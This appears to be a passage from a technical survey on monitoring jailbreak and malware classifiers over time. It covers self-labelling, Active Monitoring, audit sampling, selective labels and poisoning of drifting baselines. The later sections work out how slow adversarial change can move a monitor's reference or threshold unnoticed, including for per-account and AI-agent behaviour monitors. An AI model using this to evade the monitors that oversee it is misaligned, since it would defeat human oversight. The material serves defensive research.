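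The classifier was a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the first month of data with human labels. Without updates, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues then combined cumulative retraining with self-labelling. Each week:

1. The current classifier labels all of the week's prompts.
2. The prompts join the training set with these labels, as if the labels were correct.
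3. A new classifier trains on everything collected so far and labels the following week.

They compared this with retraining on correct labels for every prompt, which would require human review of all traffic. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught after the first month, averaged over ten runs:

| | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
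| Weekly retraining on self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labels worked as well as human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new template was usually similar enough to earlier ones that the current classifier labelled it correctly, though with less confidence. Retraining on that label raised the classifier's confidence, which helped it recognise the next variation. The frozen classifier's confidence fell month by month because it was never retrained on the intermediate templates.

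The dataset makes this task easier than it would be in deployment, because its 3,000 jailbreaks use only 76 templates, so each template appears about 39 times on average. Once the classifier has labelled a template correctly, later examples repeat the same text with a different question. Earlier labels would help less if attackers reworded every attempt.

Second, jailbreaks make up 17% of the data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 19,650 benign prompts produce about 20 wrong attack labels, against thousands of correct ones. In the running example, the same rate produces about 1,000 wrong attack labels and only 80 correct ones. An operator could accept only attack labels with very high scores. But new jailbreaks tend to score lower than old ones, so a high threshold would remove many of the examples needed for the update.

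The most important limit is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers who either don't know about the classifier or don't try to evade it. The JailbreakChat templates evolved to get past chatbots' own safety training, and users voted for the ones that worked. Nobody wrote them to fool this classifier or to steer its next round of training. The study also covers only reusable, handwritten jailbreaks that work in a single message. It is good evidence that self-labelling can follow slow drift in such attacks, but it doesn't show that self-labelling is safe against an attacker who knows about it.

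### When self-labels fail

Piet and colleagues also changed the conditions to find out where the method breaks down. All figures below are shares of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Condition | No retraining | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
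| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month of initial labels, training on the most uncertain half | 98.0% | 97.8% | not tested |
| One month of initial labels, training on the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | 96.8% | not tested |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Same Llama model frozen, training only a classifier on top | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

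These results come from a single run of each variant, and the fixed classifier's 98.0% is uncertain by about 2 points. Small differences from that figure therefore mean little, but the gaps between self-labels and human labels are clear.

A classifier that starts with one week of labels makes more mistakes, and self-labelling keeps them in the training set. Such a classifier couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly self-labelling, compared with 95.5% for the fixed classifier, but monthly retraining gave almost no gain. With a month of initial labels, monthly and weekly retraining performed equally well on the last month of data. Good initial labels therefore seem to reduce the need for frequent updates.

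Training only on uncertain prompts was meant to save computing time, since these are the prompts most likely to have drifted. But the classifier is also most likely to mislabel them. They can be an excellent choice for human review, because a reviewer can supply the correct label.

The setup in the last row of the table is closest to a linear probe, because the language model stays frozen and only a small classifier is trained. Training on self-labels made the classifier slightly worse, while training on human labels raised its detection rate to 99.9%. The frozen model already contained the information the classifier needed, but self-labelling didn't help the classifier use it.

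Self-labelling also performs badly in malware detection. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) updated classifiers every quarter on ELSA, a dataset of Android apps, and every month on EMBER, a dataset of Windows files. They added self-labels only for the items on which the classifier was most confident, which made up between 10% and 80% of each new batch.

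On both EMBER and ELSA, classifiers retrained on self-labels caught less malware on average than classifiers that were not retrained, whatever the settings. At a 1% false positive rate, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) caught an average of 56.6% of EMBER malware without retraining, 47.4% to 52.3% with self-labels, and 86.7% with correct labels for everything. On ELSA, a linear classifier caught 74.9% without retraining and 65.3% to 73.9% with self-labels.

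Starting accuracy probably explains much of the difference from the jailbreak results. A classifier that catches nearly all attacks produces nearly correct labels, whereas one that misses a quarter or more of the malware adds many of those misses to the training set as benign. Minnei and colleagues' classifiers also used fixed input features, much like the classifier on top of the frozen Llama model. Before relying on self-labels, an operator can have people check a random sample and measure the error rates for attacks and benign prompts separately.

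Even an accurate classifier can fail on an attack unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested theirs on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods for generating jailbreaks, neither of which appears in their dataset. They combined 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG strings with 50 harmful questions each and kept the prompts that produced harmful answers. The self-trained classifier detected 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts. If 1,000 of these AutoDAN prompts had arrived in one week, self-labelling would have added about 900 of them to the training set as benign.

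### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues' second method, Active Monitoring, judges a prompt by its effect on a language model instead of its wording. A reusable jailbreak should work with many different harmful questions, so the method tries it on ten new ones:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's answer to the original prompt. The test continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful question and replaces the question with a placeholder.
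3. The system inserts ten harmful questions, one at a time. Each asks for a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and Mistral-7B, a small language model, refuses all of them without a jailbreak.
4. Mistral-7B answers each version, and the moderation tool records the type of harm in each answer.
5. The system labels the prompt a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five different types of harm.

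Counting types of harm is a better way to identify reusable jailbreaks than counting harmful answers. A long role-play prompt may lead the model to ignore each new question and repeat the same violent story ten times. Those ten harmful answers contain only one type of harm, so the system doesn't count the prompt as a reusable jailbreak.

Active Monitoring needs no training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. It did worse than the self-trained classifier on familiar attacks but much better on new ones, detecting 51% of the effective AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months.

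The test misses jailbreaks written for a single harmful request, because they don't work with other questions, and very long prompts that leave Mistral little room to answer. Strings of nonsense can cause errors in the model that separates the jailbreak from the question. The test also runs on a different model from the one that users attack, so it would miss a jailbreak that works only on the deployed chatbot. Mistral sometimes answers a harmful question without any jailbreak, which causes false alarms.

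The first step uses a moderation tool to choose which prompts to test. Piet and colleagues considered using the self-trained classifier instead, but that would have left the attacks it missed untested. About 57% of those missed attacks produced a harmful answer, and Active Monitoring could detect 75% of these, or 43% of all the misses.

Active Monitoring produces false positives, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show possible new attacks to human analysts rather than to label training data automatically. At a 1% false positive rate, a million prompts would produce about 10,000 false candidates. The analysts would add confirmed attacks to the classifier's training set.

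### Attacks that reviewers never see

Many review teams look only at what the monitor flags. In the running example, such a team would review 1,080 alarms per million prompts and find 80 attacks. The 20 missed attacks would stay among the 998,920 prompts that nobody reads. Because the team would know only about the attacks the monitor caught, the detection rate in its records would be 100%, although the real rate is 80%.

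Retraining on these reviews also introduces a bias. Reviewers can only confirm an alarm or mark it as false, so all 1,000 of their corrections train the classifier to lower its scores. If the operator also treats every unflagged prompt as benign, the 20 missed attacks enter the next training set with the wrong label.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where whether a case has a known outcome depends on an earlier decision. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers already knew a similar problem as verification bias. If doctors follow a first test with a definitive one for only some patients, the measured accuracy of the first test can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields where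 the problem occurs.

Labelled prompts have a different distribution from all prompts, so a classifier that makes few errors on reviewed prompts may make many on the rest. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains this difference in distribution for the general case. One common correction weights each reviewed prompt by 1 divided by its chance of being reviewed, so a prompt with a 1% chance counts as 100 prompts. This can't work if unflagged prompts have no chance of review, because none of them are in the labelled data to be weighted. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when labels are selective, even if the data contain everything that influenced the decisions that determined which cases were labelled.

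Reviewers who check only flagged items can also underestimate how much the missed ones matter. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a statistical study that used AI-generated labels on postings, about 95% of the positive labels were correct, but the final estimate was nearly 40% too low, mainly because the AI had missed positive cases. The study's remedy was to audit flagged and unflagged items separately.

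### How many unflagged prompts to review

A random audit of unflagged prompts gives each missed attack a chance of discovery. If a share p of unflagged prompts are missed attacks, the probability that n reviews find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack, the operator needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) reviews, where p is the fraction of unflagged prompts that are missed attacks. This is close to 3/p when p is small. If one unflagged prompt in 10,000 is a missed attack, the operator needs about 30,000 reviews, which would take one person 375 working days at 80 reviews a day. The monitor in the running example misses one attack per 50,000 unflagged prompts, so it needs about 150,000 reviews.

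These numbers are only for finding one miss, and one miss is weak evidence of how common misses are. If 30,000 reviews find exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. To estimate the rate with a standard error of about 20% of its value, the operator needs to find around 25 misses, which would take about 250,000 reviews if the rate is one in 10,000.

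Finding no attacks is also weak evidence that the monitor misses few. If reviewers check 30,000 unflagged prompts and find no attacks, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 100 attacks per million unflagged prompts. The monitor in the example catches 80 per million, so it could still be missing more attacks than it catches.

Operators can make audits more efficient by reviewing more prompts with scores just below the threshold. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed attacks are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged prompts. About 2,000 random reviews within that group give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The other five attacks are spread among nearly 989,000 prompts, so the same chance of finding one would take about 590,000 reviews. A near-threshold audit therefore needs relatively few reviews to find attacks that the classifier narrowly missed,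 but it rarely finds attacks that the classifier scored as clearly benign. Operators also need to review some low-scoring prompts, and they should record each prompt's chance of selection so that they can weight the results correctly.

An independent test can also narrow the search. If Active Monitoring flagged 43% of the 20 missed attacks, along with 10,000 false candidates, reviewers would find one missed attack per 1,200 reviews instead of one per 50,000. This estimate assumes that Piet and colleagues' rates hold for other traffic. Active Monitoring would still miss some attacks, so the random audit remains useful as a check on both systems.

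### Choosing which recent items to label

An audit measures what a monitor misses, while an update needs the labels that will improve the classifier most. The best items for the two purposes can differ. Minnei and colleagues compared eight ways to choose recent malware samples for labelling, with enough labels for 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of each new batch. Three of them illustrate the main differences:

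- random selection
- selecting the items on which the classifier is least certain
- BADGE, which estimates how each item would change the classifier in training and picks items that would change it strongly and in different ways

The table gives the average share of malware caught at a 1% false positive rate. The classifier is linear for ELSA and a random forest for EMBER.

| Share of new items labelled | ELSA: random | ELSA: uncertain | ELSA: BADGE | EMBER: random | EMBER: uncertain | EMBER: BADGE |
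|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 74.9% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 72.9% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| 100% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

With 10% of the labels, BADGE came within 2 points of full labelling on EMBER and slightly exceeded it on ELSA. When few items are labelled, choosing them poorly can waste the labels. Retraining on ELSA with 1% random labels was worse than not retraining, and choosing the 1% most uncertain files on EMBER was much worse than choosing at random. A batch of uncertain items may contain many near-copies of the same case, which BADGE avoids by selecting varied items.

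Minnei and colleagues also combined the two kinds of label by retraining the classifier on human labels and then letting it label some of the remaining items. This helped mainly when people labelled less than 2% of the batch. With more human labels, the self-labels helped little or made the classifier slightly worse. The best results came from adding only a modest number of self-labels. The reported gains may be overstated, because for each dataset they show only the self-labelling settings that scored best in the test.

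The percentages don't carry over to a chatbot. For ELSA, 10% of a quarter's apps is about 1,375 labels, or 17 days of work at 80 a day. A service with a million prompts a day would need 100,000 labels every day to reach 10%. Malware also makes up a tenth of the apps in ELSA, so even a random sample contains plenty of it. A random sample of the same number of chatbot prompts would probably contain no attacks.

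Amalapuram and colleagues set the budget as a fixed number of labels, between 50 and 250 a month. Their method, SEED, starts with a period in which 20% of the training items have labels. It matches each unlabelled item to a very similar labelled one and trains the classifier to treat the two alike. It leaves out any item that has no close enough match.

For later months, SEED selects items close to its stored examples for an analyst to label, with half the budget for items near known malware and half for items near known benign software. This worked better than choosing the items farthest from all stored examples, which Amalapuram and colleagues first considered as a way to find new malware. Most of those distant items were benign, because benign software is more common and also changes, and training on them biased the classifier toward benign labels.

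The comparison below tests SEED against HCL, an earlier method that also selects items for analysts. Both received the same 20% of initial labels. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over the later months. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Labels per month | BODMAS: SEED | BODMAS: HCL | AndroZoo: SEED | AndroZoo: HCL | APIGraph: SEED | APIGraph: HCL |
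|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.532 | 0.839 | 0.536 | 0.915 | 0.946 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.613 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.948 |
| 250 | 0.810 | 0.571 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.944 | 0.963 |

SEED scored higher than HCL at every budget on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files, and AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps. On BODMAS, it scored higher with 50 labels a month than HCL did with 250. On AndroZoo, its lead shrank from 0.303 with 50 labels a month to 0.031 with 250. HCL scored higher at every budget on APIGraph, another Android collection. Amalapuram and colleagues attribute this to the way the dataset's features group related malware, which HCL can exploit. Each result is an average of only three runs. Full labelling can still give much better results. On AndroZoo, one standard method trained on all the labels scored 0.938.

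Favouring familiar items, as SEED does, suits malware that evolves from earlier families. A jailbreak unlike any earlier one would be far from the stored attacks, so the same rule might never select it. Choosing the farthest prompts wouldn't solve this, because in traffic with one attack per 10,000 prompts, almost all unusual prompts are benign. To find such a jailbreak, an operator needs a random audit or a test of what the prompt does.

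### Waiting for better labels

Some labels become more accurate with time. Antivirus engines often give conflicting verdicts on a new file, and Amalapuram and colleagues cite research showing that the combined verdict can take weeks or months to settle. Similarly, a chatbot operator may learn in June that a strange prompt from April was an early version of a jailbreak that has since become common.

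A wrong label does lasting damage if the example enters the replay store, because later training rounds use it again and again. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore tested a delay of 1, 3 or 11 months before new items enter the store. To simulate bad labels, they flipped between 10% and 80% of them. The results for APIGraph, with 5% of the initial data labelled, were:

| Labels flipped | No delay | 1 month | 3 months | 11 months |
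|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| 40% | 0.359 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| 80% | 0.076 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

The benefit was smaller on BODMAS. With 40% of the labels flipped, a one-month delay raised the score from 0.717 to 0.795, and with 10% flipped it made almost no difference.

The recovery at 80% shows that the delayed labels were mostly correct, since no classifier could learn so well from mostly wrong labels. The experiment therefore measures the value of corrected labels but not how long real labels take to be corrected. If corrections take three months, labels stored after a one-month delay would still contain many errors.

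Waiting for labels also conflicts with exponential decay of example weights. With a half-life of one week, an example whose label arrives after four weeks has only a sixteenth of the weight of a new one, though an attack with the 52-week half-life keeps 95%. An operator can use confirmed attacks at once and hold back only doubtful examples, checking their labels again before they enter the replay store. When a new jailbreak is discovered, the operator can also search stored traffic for earlier uses and relabel any that the monitor had marked as benign.

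## Why slow adversarial change can pass a decaying baseline

Correcting labels fixes mistakes about individual prompts, but an attacker can also shift a monitor's reference with prompts that nobody has mislabelled. If the reference is a decaying average of recent traffic, a slow enough change becomes part of it before any single prompt looks unusual. Most research on this kind of manipulation, which security researchers call poisoning, comes from computer security, where detectors for network traffic, industrial plants and malware also learn from the data they monitor.

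The argument that a slow attacker can get past a decaying reference has four premises:

- The inputs that the monitor watches also enter its update.
- The update treats every input that raised no alarm as normal.
- Clean observations from the past lose weight.
- The attacker supplies enough of the traffic.

If all four hold, inputs near the edge of what the monitor accepts shift the reference toward them, and the edge moves with the reference. An input that would have raised an alarm at the start can eventually pass as normal. This also requires a series of acceptable inputs leading from normal traffic to the attack, which doesn't always exist.

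### A steady ramp

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a score is more than 3σ above a decaying average of past scores, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If the mean score starts to rise by v with each observation, a decaying average with update fraction a eventually trails the mean by v/a. With v = 0.001σ and a = 0.01, the gap settles at 0.1σ within a few hundred observations and stays there as long as the rise continues.

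After 10,000 observations, the mean has moved by 10σ. The table gives the share of scores that raise an alarm at three points along the ramp, for three kinds of reference. The cumulative average includes only scores since the ramp began.

| Observations | Rise in the mean | Fixed reference | Cumulative average | Decaying average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1σ | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 3σ | 50% | 6.7% | 0.19% |
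| 10,000 | 10σ | almost 100% | 97.7% | 0.19% |

Without any drift, the decaying average would give an alarm rate of 0.14%. Over the whole ramp, the operator sees about 19 alarms instead of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the end, a score 10σ above the original mean is ordinary, and only scores more than about 13σ above that mean raise an alarm.

Honest users could cause the same ramp by asking harder questions each week. The average follows both changes equally well because it contains no information about who caused them. An operator who sets the update fraction to track honest drift closely also shrinks the gap, which is this monitor's only sign of hostile drift.

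A slower average makes the attack take longer but doesn't prevent it. With a = 0.001, the same ramp would open a gap of 1σ and raise the alarm rate to 2.3%. A ramp one-tenth as fast would again keep the gap within 0.1σ, and the mean would move by 10σ in 100,000 observations instead of 10,000.

Ginart and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring windows of 75 scores has the same weakness. On this ramp, the means of the two windows would differ by only 0.075σ on average, while random noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.16σ.

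### What the update lets in

The ramp calculation assumes that the scores being monitored also update the baseline. An operator can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed, but then it won't adjust to non-adversarial change.

If scores do enter the update, the operator can exclude those that raised an alarm. Without this filter or an upper limit on scores, a single score 1,000σ above the mean would shift a decaying average with a = 0.01 by 10σ. With the filter, each score used in the update is at most 3σ above the current reference and can raise it by at most 0.03σ. Moving the reference by 10σ then takes at least 333 observations, even if the attacker supplies every one.

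The filter therefore limits the speed of the movement but not the distance, because it compares each score with the current reference. After every accepted step, it accepts slightly higher scores. The filter can also help the attacker if the monitor flags unusually low scores as well as high ones. Once the reference has moved far enough, the filter rejects ordinary benign scores, so the reference is no longer updated with the traffic that would pull it back.

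Human review of accepted inputs would remove the harmful ones, but an attacker may still be able to move the baseline with unusual inputs that are harmless.

### How much old data slows an attacker

The ramp used one score per prompt. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a detector that describes each item by many features. The detector raises an alarm when a new item is farther than a fixed radius from the centroid, which is the average of all accepted items. Only items within the radius are accepted.

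Suppose the centroid starts as the average of n clean items, and the attacker then supplies every new item. Let D be the centroid's movement toward the target attack, measured in radii. An accepted item is at most one radius from the centroid, which limits how far it can move the centroid.

If the detector remembers everything, the first hostile item has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the second 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i hostile items,

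D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

With exponential decay and an update fraction of 1/n, every new item has the same weight, 1/n, no matter how many came before it. The limit is then

D ≤ i/n

Solving for i gives the smallest number of hostile items that could move the centroid by a given distance. It is n·(eᴰ − 1) with full memory and n·D with decay. For n = 1,000:

| Movement needed, in radii | Full memory | Decay |
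|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

In 2006, Nelson and Joseph found that when a detector remembers all past data, the effort needed to defeat it grows exponentially with the distance the attacker must shift its baseline. Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof but considered the result of little practical use, because such a detector can't adjust when normal traffic changes. They concluded that if the detector has finite memory, an attacker who controls all the traffic can defeat it with effort that grows only in proportion to that distance.

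The table also shows that forgetting makes a large difference only when the attack is far from normal traffic. For an attack that is 0.18 radii outside the boundary, full memory raises the effort required of the attacker by less than a tenth. The argument therefore doesn't depend on old data losing weight, because an attacker can also poison a detector with full memory.

Other ways of forgetting aren't safer. Kloft and Laskov found that the centroid also moves in proportion to the number of hostile items when the detector deletes its oldest item or a random one. In their simulations with 100 stored items, the attack also progressed at a steady rate when the detector deleted the stored item most similar to the new one, which they had expected to give more protection because it keeps the memory diverse. With many features, this detector was even easier to move than one with a decaying average.

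These results assume that the detector starts from clean data and keeps a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov consider a fixed radius realistic because operators usually set such limits by hand after inspecting alarms. They warn that a radius that updates automatically would give attackers a second thing to manipulate.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

An attacker who shares the traffic with honest users faces a much stricter limit. Suppose a share ν of the items is hostile and the rest is benign traffic that hasn't changed. Each hostile item can move the centroid forward by up to 1/n of a radius, while each benign item pulls it back, on average, by D/n. The expected change per item is therefore at most

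(ν − (1 − ν)·D)/n

As the centroid moves away, the pull of the benign items grows, and at some distance it cancels the push. Setting the expression to zero gives the limit on the expected movement:

D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

On average, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centroid at most about 0.053 radii, and one who controls 50% can move it at most one radius. An attack that needs to move the centroid farther than its limit fails however long it lasts, as long as random fluctuations around the average are small.

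An attacker gains little by continuing for longer, because the centroid covers 95% of the distance to its limit within about 3n/(1 − ν) items, which is 3,150 for n = 1,000 and a share ν of 5%. The update fraction, 1/n, affects how quickly the centroid approaches the limit but not where the limit is. A smaller fraction also reduces the random fluctuations that could carry the centroid past the limit.

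The ramp requires a large share of the traffic for the same reason. If accepted scores can be at most 3σ above the reference, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can raise the reference by only about 0.16σ. The attacker would need 77% of the traffic to raise it by 10σ while all benign scores still enter the average.

This limit assumes that the detector accepts all benign items. In reality, the moving boundary would exclude some of them, which increases the attacker's share of the accepted items. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state when it rejects more than a share α of benign items. The limit on the expected movement becomes

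D ≤ (ν + α·(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)·(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. The formula requires benign traffic to be distributed symmetrically along the attack direction. The operator must also be able to measure the false positive rate, for example by holding back new data for a day and checking it before the update.

The weakest assumption in both versions is that the average of benign traffic stays constant. If it did, an operator would have little reason to forget old data. When benign traffic drifts, it pulls the centroid toward its new average, and the formula limits, at best, how much the attacker can add to that drift. An attacker who pushes in the same direction as the drift would need to add less.

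### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on web requests they had recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They generated the attacks by launching 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code) in a virtual network. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and its radius gave a false positive rate of 0.1%.

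All the exploits were close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. For these distances, the formula predicts that an attacker needs 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated poisoning for the nearest and the farthest exploit:

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Poisoning failed at | Poisoning succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

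The predictions were accurate, at least for these two cases. A longer memory would have given the detector little extra protection at distances this short.

In another experiment, the attacker supplied all new requests, and all 20 exploits eventually passed. The detector had learned from 250 clean requests and, at each update, deleted the stored request most similar to the new one. The attacker needed between 2% and 35% as many requests as the detector had learned from. The attack progressed at about half the theoretical pace for a decaying average, partly because some combinations of features don't correspond to any request that someone can send.

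How hard it is for an attacker to reach a 5% share depends on the service's traffic. At 1,000 prompts an hour, the attacker would need to add about 53 prompts an hour, and at a million prompts an hour, about 53,000.

### Slow poisoning of network and plant detectors

A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns the directions in which a network's traffic varies most, treats them as normal, and raises an alarm when new traffic doesn't fit them. Unlike a centroid, these directions describe how traffic on different links varies together. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) compared short attacks with slow ones, called Boiling Frog attacks, that distort what the detector learns over several rounds of training. Spreading an attack over time greatly reduced the extra traffic it needed but made it only moderately longer. Even small attacks weakened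 the detector considerably.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues' *Antidote* (2009) evaluated poisoning of the same type of detector and developed a defence based on a more robust form of PCA. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squared deviations, so a few large bursts of traffic can change which directions count as normal. A robust version gives extreme observations less influence. The weakness in these studies therefore comes partly from how the detector estimates normal traffic, not only from continued updating.

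Detectors for industrial plants initially seemed harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), the detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input. Trained on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. The detector retrained regularly on recent readings that had raised no alarm.

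Kravchik and Shabtai used recordings from a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. They chose ten attacks in which someone falsifies a sensor reading, for example to make a full tank look empty so that it overflows. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule. Poisoning counted as a success only if the detector then accepted the false reading and still raised no false alarms on normal data.

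None of the ten attacks succeeded at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the false readings less extreme, four attacks passed, at 34% to 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

One reason they give is that the readings obey physical laws. The water level in a tank has to agree with the flow into it, so a false level is hard to reconcile with a true flow, even if the level changes slowly. The network also had few parameters, so it was difficult to teach it the false readings without making it worse at reconstructing normal ones. In such a system, a gradual path from normal readings to the attack may not exist.

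In a follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) simulated seven attacks on water-level sensors in the same plant, with less reassuring results. The simpler of their two poisoning methods got all seven attacks past the detector when it examined two time steps at once, and six of the seven when it examined 10 to 30. The successful attacks took between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences.

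The size of the false readings probably explains part of the difference. In the later study, the false readings differed from the true readings by no more than the range of normal readings. Some recorded attacks in the earlier study went far beyond that range. In one, a sensor reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest reading in training was 1. The later study also left out the attacks on flow and pressure sensors. Its result is good evidence that an autoencoder isn't safe from poisoning merely because it is a neural network trained on physical data.

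The attacker's share of the data still mattered. In tests with artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. Given unlimited time, their methods could make the detector accept almost any false signal. They considered unlimited time unrealistic, because normal changes in the plant would eventually undo the poisoning and a human operator would have more time to notice it.

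### A classifier and a drift detector together

All these studies attacked a single detector, but many operators combine a classifier with a drift detector that sends unusual items to human reviewers. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this combination in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Each month, analysts inspected the 500 files that the drift detector ranked most unusual. Malware passed only if the classifier labelled it benign and the drift detector left it out of those 500.

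The poisoned files were correctly labeled, harmless programs with a hidden pattern added. After retraining on them, the classifier tended to treat the pattern as a sign that a file was harmless, so malware with the same pattern could pass. The simulated attacker knew only 10% of the original training data and had to design the pattern using substitute models.

When the classifier was the only defense, the strongest version of the pattern let between 87% and 100% of malware files pass, depending on the dataset, the substitute model and the number of poisoned files. Adding more poisoned files left the attack's success rate unchanged or raised it slightly.

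Adding a drift detector changed this relationship. With CADE, one of the two detectors that Yang and colleagues tested, more poisoned files could lower the overall success rate. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each file into a short list of numbers, then measures its distance from the average benign file and the average malware file. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder also has to reconstruct each file from its compressed form, so it must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. There isn't enough room for all of them near the average benign file, so it places files with the pattern farther out, where they look unusual.

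The measurements support this explanation only for some designs. On BODMAS, the collection of Windows files, the average distance between malware with the pattern and the average benign file in a small autoencoder was 1.15 after 100 poisoned files and 2.33 after 1,000. In a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. When the attacker designed the pattern on a substitute classifier instead of a substitute autoencoder, the distance in the small autoencoder hardly changed. An operator therefore can't assume that extra poisoning will make the attacker's malware easier for a drift detector to catch.

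The experiment's review budget was also generous. The 500 files were 8% of the month's files in BODMAS and 12% in AndroZoo, the Android collection. Covering the same percentages of a million prompts would take about 80,000 and 122,000 reviews. With a smaller budget, more poisoned items would escape inspection.

This study supports only part of the argument about slow change. It shows that poisoning can work even when every label is correct, and that a second detector can alter the effect of additional poisoned data. But the attacker poisoned the system in a single round of retraining, and neither detector used exponential decay. The study therefore did not test how well the combined detectors would resist gradual change over many updates.

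### How far the results apply to language-model monitors

None of these experiments involved a monitor for a language model. The ramp calculation applies to any baseline that averages scores, whether they come from network packets or prompts. The centroid formulas apply directly only if a monitor checks whether each prompt's features, such as its embedding, fall within a fixed radius of an average. For other designs, the evidence is indirect.

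The most important factor is probably whose traffic the reference covers. A single attacker would find it hard to supply 5% of the prompts to a large chatbot service. But many monitors could reasonably keep a separate reference for each account, because attacks stand out more there. The user then supplies all the data in that reference, so the limit of ν/(1 − ν) no longer applies. The same is true if a monitor compares an AI agent's actions with that agent's own past behaviour. Even an unintended gradual change in the agent would then shift the reference.

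If the operator reduces each hour of traffic to a single average to limit the effect of floods, the attacker's influence on that average depends on their share of the hour's traffic. In an hour with ten honest prompts, ten hostile ones make up half the traffic.

A threshold can be much easier to move than an average. Consider the rule that raises the threshold after every false alarm and lowers it slightly after every correct pass, with a target false positive rate r of 1%. Suppose that a share ν of the benign prompts comes from an attacker, is truly harmless and always raises an alarm. The rule settles when the false positive rate on everyone else's prompts is

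(r − ν)/(1 − ν)

With ν = 0.5%, other users' false positive rate falls to about 0.5%. In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, the higher threshold raises the share of missed attacks from 20% to 28%. Once ν exceeds 1%, no balance exists, and the threshold keeps rising as long as the attacker can produce harmless prompts that score above it. Every label is correct throughout, as in the Toronto experiment. By comparison, a 1% share moves a centroid by at most about 0.01 radii on average.

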